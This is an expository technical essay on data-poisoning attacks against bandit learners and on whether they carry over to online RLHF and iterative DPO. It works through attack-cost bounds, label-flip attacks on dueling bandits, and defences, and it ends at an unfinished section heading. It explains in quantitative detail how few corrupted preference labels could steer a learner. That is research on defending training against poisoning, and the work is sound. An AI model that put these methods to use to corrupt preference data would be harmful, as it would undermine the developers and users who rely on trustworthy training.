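# Do bandit poisoning results transfer to online RLHF and iterative DPO?

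## Bandits, online RLHF and iterative DPO, and how the cost of an attack is counted

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a language model to produce more of what people prefer. Anyone who can alter those marks can, to some extent, alter the model. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of a system's training data "data poisoning".

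Some of the most precise results on how much corruption an attacker needs are about multi-armed bandits, which are simpler learners than language models. An attacker who watches a bandit and corrupts its feedback as it learns can take control of it, and the total corruption needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is worrying because language models that train in repeated rounds on fresh preferences look much like bandits. Whether the result applies to them depends on details of both kinds of training.

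### The bandit loop

A bandit learner has K options, called arms (the name comes from slot machines). In each round it pulls one arm and receives a random reward, but it does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The total number of rounds is the horizon, T.

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two articles. Readers click on article A 60% of the time and article B 50% of the time, but the site's operators do not know these rates. Each visitor is a round, and a click is a reward of 1. Regret is the expected number of clicks lost compared with always showing the better article. Showing B loses 0.1 clicks on average, so a site that shows B to 100 of its first 1,000 visitors has a regret of 10.

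A site that always shows the article with the best average so far can get stuck on the worse one. Suppose the first reader of A leaves without clicking and the first reader of B clicks. A's average is now 0 and B's can never fall to 0, so the site shows B, the worse article, forever. The learner therefore has to explore, which means pulling arms that currently look worse. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study two standard ways of exploring. An ε-greedy learner picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average, and ε usually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current round. If ε is 2/t and the site starts by showing each article once, it will make about 12 random choices in its first 1,000 rounds and about 26 in its first million.

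The other learner, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t / N_i}$, where σ measures how noisy the rewards are and $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i. While an arm isn't being pulled, its bonus grows slowly until the learner tries it again. Well-tuned learners of both kinds keep their regret to the order of log T because they keep trying inferior arms, but less and less often.

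A dueling bandit picks two arms per round, and its only feedback is which of them won. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Bandit*, describe the problem by a table of probabilities $p_{ij}$, the chance that arm i beats arm j. They assume that one arm, the Condorcet winner, beats every other arm more than half the time. The other arms can form a cycle, in which B usually beats C, C usually beats D and D usually beats B. They add 2 to the regret for a round in which neither arm is the Condorcet winner, and 1 if only one of them is. The learner they study, RUCB, counts wins for every pair, adds a bonus as UCB does, and keeps as candidates the arms that could still plausibly win at least half their duels against each rival. It then pits a candidate against the rival that could plausibly beat it most often.

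### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF also relies on comparisons, because people struggle to give a response an absolute score and find it easier to say which of two they prefer (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). *RLHF Workflow*, the paper that gives this reason, traces the idea back to dueling bandits. When RLHF is treated as a bandit problem, a prompt x is the context, a response y is an arm, and the language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response.

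The usual assumption about the labels is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, not the noise level in the UCB bonus. A response is preferred with probability 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if its reward is higher by 2. Honest labels are therefore noisy, and even when the rewards differ by 2, about one label in eight marks the lower-reward response as preferred. The probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

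Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide standard RLHF into three phases. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good examples. Next comes a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable parameters φ that gives each response a score. The developer fits it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

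where $y_w$ is the response that the label records as the winner, $y_l$ is the loser and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, that pair contributes 0.13 to the loss. Flip the label and the same pair contributes 2.13, and the training pressure now runs towards closing the gap and reversing it.

In the last phase the developer trains the policy to score well with the reward model while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after the first phase. The objective is

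$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies agree and rises as they part. The strength β sets the price of parting. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 10% and training would raise it to 50%, scaling the other responses down in proportion. The divergence is then 0.51, which costs 0.05 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.51 units at β = 1. The gain is 0.4 times that response's lead over the average of the others, so the move pays at β = 0.1 if the lead exceeds about 0.13, and at β = 1 only if it exceeds about 1.28. (Notation varies. Dong and colleagues write η for β, and some papers use η for its inverse.)

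Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Because the objective has an exact solution, Rafailov and colleagues could turn the formula round and express the reward through the policy itself. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, which compares an implied score s for the winner with one for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

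$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and the other symbols are as before. The ratio inside the logarithm measures how much more likely a response is under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference policy, and the score $s_\theta(y)$ serves as a reward. At the start $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both scores are zero and every pair contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. Each training step then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and changes them more for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

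### Training in rounds

Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, while in online RLHF the developer keeps collecting new labels on the current model's outputs. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats online RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. One round of its loop runs as follows.

1. The developer updates the model on all the comparisons to date, including any older dataset.
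2. The developer samples a batch of m prompts.
3. For each prompt, two versions of the model write one response each. One version is the best policy that the data currently support. The other is there to make the comparison informative, and may be the reference policy or a deliberately exploratory variant.
4. A labeller marks the better response in each pair.
5. The m new comparisons join the dataset, and the next round begins.

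In practice the rounds are slow. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 typically ran about one a week, with crowdworkers comparing the newest models' answers. Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

Iterative DPO follows the same pattern with the DPO loss as the update. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) describe the procedure in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. The developer first fits a preference model, which predicts which of two responses a person would choose, to an existing dataset. The current policy then generates several responses to each prompt in a new batch. The developer uses the preference model to select the best and worst responses as $y_w$ and $y_l$, then runs a DPO update on these pairs. The developer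 repeats the sampling and the update, usually on a fresh slice of the prompts. In their experiments on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, three such rounds beat a single offline DPO run that started from the same data, and they attribute a good part of the gain to the separate preference model.

This version needs no human labels after the start. Dong and colleagues use a similar method, because open-source projects usually cannot afford to have people label every round. A corrupted human label then reaches the later rounds only through the preference model. In other versions, people do label each new batch, or the language model itself acts as judge. "Iterative DPO" covers all of these versions, which give an attacker very different opportunities. They also differ in the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues measure every round against the original model (a fixed reference),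 while some other developers measure each round against the previous round's model (a moving reference).

### What the attacker sees and changes

Jun and colleagues describe a bandit algorithm run by Bob and attacked by Alice. In each round, Bob pulls an arm and the world generates a reward. Alice sees both, subtracts an amount $\alpha_t$ of her choosing (possibly zero), and passes the result to Bob, who does not know she is there. She does not know the arms' true average rewards. Her target is an arm that is not the best, and she succeeds if Bob pulls it in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds. On the news site, she might promote article B by deleting clicks on article A. Her attack cost is the sum of all the changes, $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$, which need grow only with log T against ε-greedy and UCB learners.

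Alice is adaptive because she chooses each corruption after seeing what Bob has done. Work on defences also assumes this order. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker observe the learner's action before altering the reward, and caps the total alteration at a budget C. A static attacker fixes every corruption in advance, but may know more than Alice does. In the static dueling attacks that Lyu and colleagues describe, the adversary knows all the outcomes or preference probabilities beforehand, yet often wastes effort on pairs that the learner never compares.

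When the feedback is comparisons, the attacker can only flip labels, which reverses the recorded winner and leaves the responses unchanged. Lyu and colleagues therefore count cost as the number of flips. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for an attacker who intercepts the human labeller's answers before they reach the learner.

An adversary that can adapt doesn't always do so. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), the adversary sees the chosen pair and its label each round and may flip up to C labels in total. One of the simulated attackers flips the first C labels, and another flips labels at random until it has used all C flips. A third knows the true preferences and flips a label only if it agrees with them, which avoids using a flip on a label that noise has already made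 wrong.

In offline DPO the attacker changes the data once, before training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest set of labels to flip in a fixed dataset so that training ends within a set tolerance of the attacker's chosen policy. They contrast this with injection, where the attacker adds new comparisons, and cite earlier theory in which the number of additions has to grow in proportion to the dataset. Alice wants her arm pulled throughout the run, whereas this attacker cares only about the final model, which is mostly what matters in RLHF too.

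Both kinds of attacker have plausible counterparts in language-model training. Someone who tampers with a public preference dataset before anyone downloads it is a static attacker. A dishonest crowdworker in an online loop is closer to Alice, because they read the current model's two responses before choosing a label. But the crowdworker sees only the pairs in their own queue, while Alice sees everything.

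### Counting labels and counting shares

Bandit papers state attack cost as a total over the whole run. Most experiments on language models instead give a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is corrupt. For a dataset of known size, either figure can be converted to the other. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) lets the attacker flip at most K of N labels, which is a rate of at most K/N (K here is the number of flips, not of arms). As the dataset grows, the same total becomes a smaller rate. A set of 150 corrupt labels is 15% of a thousand comparisons, 0.015% of a million, and 0.01% of the 1.5 million comparisons that Llama 2's developers started with.

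The table compares three kinds of budget. The middle column starts at an illustrative 150 flips for a thousand labels and grows with log T.

| Labels in the run | Constant count | Count growing with log T | Constant rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) | 10 |
| 100,000 | 150 (0.15%) | 250 (0.25%) | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 (0.015%) | 300 (0.03%) | 10,000 |

The logarithmic attack poisons fifteen times as many labels as the 1% attack in a dataset of a thousand labels, but about thirty-three times fewer in a dataset of a million. An experiment that finds 1% poisoning effective at a single dataset size therefore cannot show whether the number of poisoned labels an attack needs grows logarithmically or linearly with the size of the dataset. Telling the two apart requires measuring that number at different dataset sizes.

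Whether to measure an attack by the rate or the number of false labels depends on how the attacker got in. A rate suits an attacker who supplies one label in every hundred, because their count rises with the dataset at no extra effort. The count matters to someone who has to break into a database or pay for each false label. The word "round" is also ambiguous. Xiong and colleagues run T batches of m comparisons, which gives mT labels, while in a dueling bandit T is the number of labels. A logarithm of the number of batches would be far smaller than a logarithm of the number of labels, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

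### The question, and five differences

The question is whether an attacker who adapts to a language model during online RLHF or iterative DPO has the same advantage as a bandit attacker, namely that the number of corrupt labels needed grows much more slowly than the number of labels in the run. This training differs from the setting of the bandit theorems in five ways.

- The response space is vast: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, while the bandit bounds grow with the number of arms and assume that the learner can try each one.
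- The model changes in a few large batches, so that thousands of labels may pass between one update and the next, where a bandit adjusts after every label.
- The KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model, a term that Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, note is missing from the older dueling-bandit theory, where the learner simply goes after the highest reward.
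- A reward model often stands between the labels and the policy, and it generalises from the labels it has, false ones included, to responses that nobody has compared.
- The labels come from many people, of whom the attacker may be one or a few, whereas Alice sits on the only channel between the world and Bob.

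## The 2018 attack on UCB and ε-greedy learners, and why its cost is logarithmic

If Alice knew the true average reward of every arm, she could easily control Bob. Each time he pulled an arm other than her target, she would subtract from his reward the amount by which that arm's average exceeds the target's, plus a small margin. On the news site, where readers click on article A 60% of the time and article B 50%, she would delete slightly more than one in six of the clicks on A. Bob would then see a higher click rate on B, and any competent learner would end up showing B almost all the time. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. They prove that it works on any learner whose regret grows with log T, and that its cost also grows with log T.

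The proof uses the learner's own regret guarantee. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls each inferior arm only about log T times, and the attacker makes every arm except the target look inferior. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner pulls a non-target arm, so the attack's cost is the number of those pulls multiplied by the average change per pull. The average change doesn't grow with T, so the cost grows only logarithmically.

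In practice Alice doesn't know the averages. A crude workaround is to subtract the same constant A from every non-target reward, which succeeds only if A is larger than the largest gap between another arm's average and the target's. Jun and colleagues simulated this with two arms, a non-target arm averaging 1 and a target averaging 0. With A = 1.2, the non-target arm seems to average −0.2, and Bob moves to the target. With A = 0.8, it seems to average 0.2, so Bob keeps pulling it and the attack fails even though Alice subtracts 0.8 in nearly every round. A very large A would be safe, but Alice would then subtract far more than she needs to from every arm whose gap is small.

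### Attacking without the true averages

Alice can estimate what she doesn't know, because she sees the genuine rewards before she changes them. Number the arms so that the target is arm K. After N pulls of an arm, its genuine average is probably within

$$\beta(N) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\Big(2\log N + \log\frac{\pi^2 K}{3\delta}\Big)}$$

of the truth, and the chance that this fails for any arm at any time is at most δ. When Bob pulls a non-target arm, Alice makes the smallest subtraction that brings the arm's recorded average down to the target's average minus $2\beta(N_K)$, where $N_K$ is the number of target pulls so far. The target's average may be high by luck when she does this, but it is unlikely to fall later by more than $2\beta(N_K)$, so the target stays ahead.

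This is enough against an ε-greedy learner. The target always has the best recorded average, so Bob pulls it in every round except when he explores at random. Alice cannot influence that exploration. If he explores with probability cK/t, for some constant c, each arm gets about c log T random pulls. The total cost is on the order of log T times the sum of the gaps, plus a smaller term for noise.

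In one simulation the gap and σ were both 0.1, and Bob explored with probability 1/t. He pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 when Alice was absent. At that rate, Bob explores about eight times in 10,000 rounds, and about half of those pulls go to the other arm. Those pulls and the initial pull of the other arm account for most of the six rounds in which Bob didn't pull the target.

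A UCB learner needs a little more work, because its bonus for rarely pulled arms keeps growing. Alice therefore pushes each non-target average down by a further margin $\Delta_0$, which she chooses. Bob will return to arm i only if its bonus is larger than that margin:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} > \Delta_0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad N_i < \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t.$$

This caps the number of pulls of each non-target arm at $N = 2 + (9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$, where the 2 allows for the unattacked first pull and for one last pull at the limit. The change per pull has a cap too. To hold an average down, Alice has to remove the difference between the genuine average and the recorded one, once for every pull. That difference is at most the arm's gap $\Delta_i$, plus her margin, plus an allowance for estimation error. Multiplying the two caps and adding up the non-target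 arms gives Jun and colleagues' Theorem 2:

$$\text{attack cost} \;\le\; \sum_{i<K} N\,\big(\Delta_i + \Delta_0 + 4\beta(N)\big) \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

### A million rounds and a billion

Suppose two arms have average rewards of 1 and 0, and Alice promotes the second, with σ and $\Delta_0$ both 0.1 and δ 0.05. For a million rounds, log T is 13.8 and N is 2 + 9 × 13.8, or about 126. The error allowance 4β(126) is 0.19, so the average change per pull is at most 1 + 0.1 + 0.19 = 1.29, and the total cost is at most 163. With 95% probability, Bob pulls the worse arm in all but at most 126 of the million rounds.

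For a billion rounds, log T is only 20.7, so the cap on non-target pulls rises to 189 and the cap on cost to 238. The run is a thousand times longer, but the cap on cost is only 46% higher, and the share of rounds in which Alice has to act falls from about 0.013% to 0.00002%.

Alice makes her largest changes to the rewards early in the run. Ignoring noise, Bob pulls each arm once and then returns to the better one in round 3. The target has been pulled only once, so Alice leaves a wide margin for chance and has to bring the better arm's average down to −0.72. She left its first reward of 1 unchanged, so she has to lower the second from 1 to −2.45, a change of 3.45. Bob then doesn't try that arm again until after round 100,000. The simulations also show a large early attack followed by slow growth in the cost. In one run of ten million rounds, Bob pulled the target in all but two rounds, compared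 with 156 pulls without the attack.

Alice can often lower the total cost by choosing a larger margin. If she doubles it to 0.2, each change is bigger, but Bob makes far fewer non-target pulls, and the cost bound for a million rounds drops from 163 to 51. If she knows T in advance, she can set the margin to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. Non-target pulls are then capped at 11 for any horizon, and the cost bound grows only with the square root of log T, from about 21 for a million rounds to 22 for a billion.

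### Raising the target instead

Alice could also leave the other arms alone and add to the target's reward. Jun and colleagues dismiss this option in a footnote. If the attack works, Bob pulls the target in nearly every round, and Alice has to add to the reward each time. In the example, she would add 1.1 about a million times, for a total of 1.1 million instead of 163. The cost is linear in T, even though the attacker, learner and goal are the same. It is logarithmic only if Alice puts her corruption on events that become rare once she succeeds.

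Real manipulators often do the opposite and buy good reviews for their own product. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) work out when that makes sense. Their attacker can add only fake ratings within the valid range, and only to the historical data that the learner starts from. If the target's true average is well above the lowest possible rating, low ratings for its competitors are enough, and the number of fake ratings needed grows with K log T. If the target's true average is close to the lowest rating, the attacker cannot push competitors clearly below it. The attacker then has to add high ratings for the target as well, and genuine ratings gradually dilute them.

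In that case the smallest attack on UCB that wins every round needs on the order of $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ fake ratings, about two-thirds of them for the target. For ten arms, with σ = 0.5 and ratings between 0 and 1, the leading term of their formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings for a million rounds and 14 million for a billion. These are 12% and 1.4% of the rounds, so the share still falls, but much more slowly than in the logarithmic attack.

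This attacker does nothing once the learner is running, yet in the easier case the cost is still logarithmic. An attack can therefore have a low cost without watching the learner, but watching matters a great deal when the attacker alters live rewards. Wang and colleagues compare an attacker who sees which arm the learner has pulled with one who must choose each corruption beforehand. The first corrupts rewards only when the learner pulls the best arm, which may happen only about log T times. The second has to corrupt the best arm's reward in all T rounds in case the learner pulls it, so the cost is of order T. Fake history avoids this problem because the learner counts every fake rating, whichever arms it later pulls. However, Zeng and Poon's result assumes that the learner treats its old data as fully reliable and has only a few genuine ratings per arm.

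### How cheap an attack can be

Jun and colleagues left open whether Alice can reach a cost of $\sqrt{\log T}$ without knowing the horizon, and how low her cost can go. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) answers both questions for UCB. In Zuo's attack, the margin grows by 10% each time Bob pulls a given non-target arm, so after a few pulls the exploration bonus can no longer make up the difference. With high probability, Bob pulls each non-target arm at most 14 times in a million rounds and 16 times in a billion. The total cost grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$, and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can do better, apart from factors of log log T.

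The same trick doesn't help against ε-greedy, which explores at random however bad an arm looks. Each random pull brings a new genuine reward that Alice has to offset, and Zuo shows that her cost must be at least on the order of the gap times log T. The original attack's cost against ε-greedy was already about as low as possible.

The square root also depends on the attacker being able to change rewards by any amount. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) keeps every reward between 0 and 1, even after the attack. It proves that UCB will then pull every arm at least log(t/2) times by any sufficiently late round t, whatever rewards it receives. Bob therefore keeps sampling the best arm, and an attacker whose total corruption grows more slowly than log T cannot stop him from learning. Corruption of order log T is enough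 if the attacker reports 0 whenever Bob pulls a non-target arm. The constant is larger if the target's own average is close to 0, because the other arms then look only slightly worse than the target.

Other attacks work on more than one kind of learner. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), Liu and Shroff give an adaptive attack that works without knowing which algorithm Bob runs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), Ma and Zhou drop the assumption that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. They use losses between 0 and 1 and consider a learner whose regret grows no faster than $T^\alpha$, where $½ \le \alpha < 1$.

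If the target arm's loss always stays a fixed distance below the maximum, Ma and Zhou's attacker reports the maximum loss for every other arm. Each non-target pull then adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret on the altered losses, so the learner can make only about $T^\alpha$ such pulls. The attack cost is therefore at most about $T^\alpha$, and Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm must sometimes have a cost this high. If the target's loss can reach the maximum, the attacker has to lower that loss too. The best attack they found then has a cost of about $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, and it is an open question whether a lower cost is possible.

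| Learner | Limit on the attacker | Cost that suffices | Cost that is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | None | $\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| ε-greedy, ε shrinking as 1/t | None | $\log T$ | $\log T$ |
| UCB | Rewards stay in [0, 1] | $\log T$ | $\log T$ |
| Any with regret $T^\alpha$, target's loss below the maximum | Losses stay in [0, 1], algorithm unknown | $T^\alpha$ | $T^\alpha$ |
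| Any with regret $T^\alpha$, no restriction on the target | Losses stay in [0, 1], algorithm unknown | $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $T^\alpha$ |

(The table leaves out constants and log log factors.)

Sublinear costs can still be large. Ma and Zhou attacked Exp3, a standard learner for this setting that chooses arms at random with changing probabilities. The target arm had a constant loss of 0.5 and the other arm a loss of 0. Exp3 chose the target in 81.5% of rounds over a thousand rounds, at a cost of 185, and in 98.5% over a million rounds, at a cost of 14,500. The cost per round fell from 0.19 to 0.01, but the total rose 78-fold. The UCB bound rises by less than half when the run is a thousand times longer.

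The lower a learner's regret, the smaller the budget needed to attack it. Wang and colleagues state as a general rule that if a learner's regret without an attack is R, some attack with a budget on the order of R can make its regret linear. A learner with low regret rarely pulls arms that look bad, and those are the pulls whose rewards Alice has to alter. One defense is to make the learner slower to stop pulling an arm. If the attacker's budget C is known, the learner can use a margin of uncertainty for each arm that is wide enough to cover the largest distortion that C allows. Wang and colleagues prove that this adds only about K × C to the regret, but the learner has to keep testing doubtful arms for longer even when nobody is attacking.

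### The conditions behind the logarithm

Jun and colleagues' result uses five conditions, and some of them matter more than others.

The learner has few arms. Alice has to suppress each non-target arm separately, so the cost is a sum over all of them. If every non-target arm has a gap of 1, going from two arms to a thousand raises the cost bound for a million rounds from 163 to about 168,000, and Bob may then make 126,000 non-target pulls. At around 8,000 arms, Theorem 2 no longer guarantees that he pulls the target at all.

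The attack's cost is logarithmic because the learner explores less over time. If a two-armed ε-greedy learner instead explored in 10% of rounds forever, it would pull the non-target arm at random about 50,000 times in a million rounds. Alice would have to offset each of those rewards, so her cost would be linear in T.

The learner updates after every round, so each choice reflects Alice's latest change. A learner that updated once every 10,000 rounds, which is closer to how language models are trained in batches, could pull a non-target arm 10,000 times before Alice's first change had any effect.

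The 2018 attack assumes that Alice can corrupt the reward in every non-target round. Zeng, He and colleagues consider this unrealistic in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), because someone promoting a restaurant can't rewrite the ratings that real customers give all its competitors. Their attacker can only add fake ratings within the valid range. Against UCB, the attacker waits until Bob has pulled a non-target arm a number of times proportional to log T, then adds one batch of the lowest possible ratings for that arm. With high probability, Bob doesn't pull it again before the run ends. A second version spreads smaller batches over time, and its cost is also sublinear. Both versions need the lowest valid rating to be far enough below the target's average, but neither needs to change real ratings, so the assumption that Alice can corrupt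 every non-target reward is easier to relax than the attack's other conditions.

The attack sets no limit on how much Alice can change a reward. The −2.45 she reports in round 3 would be impossible if the rewards were clicks, and it would look suspicious even where any number is allowed. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes that the learner check whether an arm's average has moved further than chance would explain. In the worked example, a test with an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5% would tolerate a difference of about 0.56 between the averages after the first and second pulls. Alice's first attack moves the average by 1.72, so Bob would catch her at once. An attack that stays within the test's limits can still succeed against UCB and ε-greedy, but only if the first reward Bob receives is not too far above the target's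 average.

An attacker with less control over the reward may be unable to force some target arms. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot change the reward but can secretly swap the arm Bob chose for another. The attacker controls UCB by swapping in the arm that seems worst whenever Bob picks a non-target arm, and the number of swaps grows with log T. If the target is the worst arm, no other arm has a lower mean reward, so no attack of this kind can make Bob pull the target almost all the time at logarithmic cost.

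## Attacks on learners that see only comparisons: a dueling bandit and a provable online RLHF algorithm

Alice has less freedom against a learner that sees only comparisons, because she can flip labels but cannot report extreme values. Lyu and colleagues prove that flips are enough to take over the dueling bandit RUCB, and that the number of flips she needs again grows with the logarithm of the horizon.

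### How RUCB rules out an arm

If arm i has won w of its N duels with arm j by round t, RUCB's optimistic estimate of i's chance of beating j is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{N}},$$

where α controls how much the learner explores. An arm belongs to the candidate set if its optimistic estimate is at least ½ against every other arm. Suppose α is 1 and arm i has won 40% of its duels with j by round 10,000. If they have met 100 times, the estimate is 0.70 and i remains a candidate. If they have met 4,000 times, the estimate is 0.45 and i is out, however well it has done against everyone else.

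RUCB fixes every arm's estimate against itself at ½, so a candidate's strongest opponent can be the candidate itself. Once every other arm's estimate against the candidate has fallen below ½, RUCB duels the candidate with itself. Without an attack, RUCB spends nearly all of a long run duelling the best arm with itself, and those rounds add no regret.

The attacker picks a win rate above ½ for the target. Whenever the target duels another arm, the attacker draws a random result at that rate and flips the label if the real result differs. The attacker leaves all other duels alone and doesn't need to know any true preferences. One losing record is enough to remove an arm from the candidate set, so even the true best arm drops out once it seems to lose to the target.

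### One pair, worked through

Suppose the target honestly wins 30% of its duels with some rival, and the attacker wants the record to show 60%. In 100 duels the target loses 70, and the cheapest plan is to flip 30 of those losses, or 43% of them. In general the share is $(\tilde p - p)/(1-p)$, where p is the honest win rate and $\tilde p$ the recorded one. This plan requires knowing p. Drawing a fresh result each time avoids that, but it turns about 42 losses into wins and 12 wins into losses, for 54 flips in all. (Lyu and colleagues' cost formula allows 43 flips per 100 duels, so its constant is too small for the rule as they describe it. The growth with T is unaffected, because a duel has only one label to flip.)

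The rival drops out of the candidate set, with probability at least 1 − δ, by the time it has met the target

$$N = \frac{\Big(\sqrt{\alpha \ln T} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln (1/\delta)}\Big)^2}{\big(\tilde p - \tfrac12\big)^2}$$

times. The table works this out for α = 1 and δ = 0.005, with an attacker who uses the cheapest plan against a rival that the target honestly beats 30% of the time.

| Target's recorded win rate | Duels, million rounds | Flips, million rounds | Duels, billion rounds | Flips, billion rounds |
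|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,857 | 857 | 3,820 | 1,146 |
| 80% | 318 | 159 | 425 | 213 |
| 95% | 142 | 92 | 189 | 123 |
| 100% | 115 | 81 | 153 | 107 |

A run a thousand times longer needs only about a third more flips. Aiming for a modest win rate reduces the flips needed per duel but increases the total, because the rival takes far longer to drop out. A target that never loses requires the fewest flips of any option in the table, though it is presumably also the easiest to notice.

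### From one pair to K arms

With K arms, the target has K − 1 rivals. The attacker has to make each rival appear to lose to the target, which takes on the order of ln T duels per rival, so it tampers with on the order of K ln T duels in total. The learner also has to compare the (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 pairs that don't include the target. RUCB may try each of these pairs on the order of ln T times before the arms involved drop out, so the number of rounds without the target is of order K² ln T. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with those rounds, but it does have to wait through them.

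Suppose there are ten arms, and the attacker raises the target's win rate against every rival from an honest 30% to a recorded 95%. This takes about 830 flipped comparisons over a million rounds and 1,100 over a billion. The bound on rounds without the target is about 9,800 over a million rounds and 14,700 over a billion. With a hundred arms, there are 4,851 pairs that don't include the target, and the bound for a million rounds rises to 1.3 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of that length.

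In an ordinary bandit, an attacker who promotes an arm by raising its rewards has to do so in nearly every round. The RUCB attacker also alters the target's own results, but needs only a logarithmic amount of corruption, because the learner ends up duelling the target with itself, which leaves no result to flip. Online RLHF has no equivalent state. Two responses that a language model samples for the same prompt usually differ, so people keep comparing them however well training has gone, and an attacker may have to keep flipping the results.

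Lyu and colleagues simulated the attack on ten arms over 500,000 rounds. Their target was the weakest arm, which would lose 95% of its duels with the best arm without the attack. The attacker raised the target's win rate to as much as 95%. The learner's regret grew by about 2 per round, the maximum possible, so it was almost never using the best arm. The attack cost grew logarithmically over the run. As they increased the number of arms, K, the attack cost grew roughly with K and the time the attacker had to wait grew roughly with K², as the theorems predict.

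The theorem guarantees less than the simulations show. Its bound on duels without the target applies only after an initial stage. For ten arms and 95% confidence, that stage lasts 6,000 rounds at α = 1 but about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds at α = 0.6, the value used in the simulations.

### Padding the estimates

Lyu and colleagues also propose a defence, Attack-Aware RUCB (AA-RUCB). The learner must know an upper limit C on the total number of flips. AA-RUCB adds a third term to each optimistic estimate, $\alpha C\sqrt{\ln t}\,/\,(N K^2)$, so that an arm with a bad record stays a candidate for longer if an attacker could have produced that record. The regret bound is of order K² ln T + C√(ln T), which equals RUCB's bound when C is zero.

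C flips can move a pair's recorded win rate by up to C/N, so the padding must be at least C/N to be sufficient. This requires √(ln t) to be at least K²/α, so the guarantee starts only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds. With ten arms and α = 0.6, that number has more than 12,000 digits. At round 500,000, the padding covers about 2% of the distortion the attacker could cause. Padding of C/N, without the factor K², would cover all of it from the start, but the learner would explore much more.

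In simulations of 500,000 rounds with budgets of about 3,500 to 35,000 flips, AA-RUCB's regret stayed well below the linear worst case. Lyu and colleagues don't report results for plain RUCB with the same budgets, so how much the padding contributed is unclear.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

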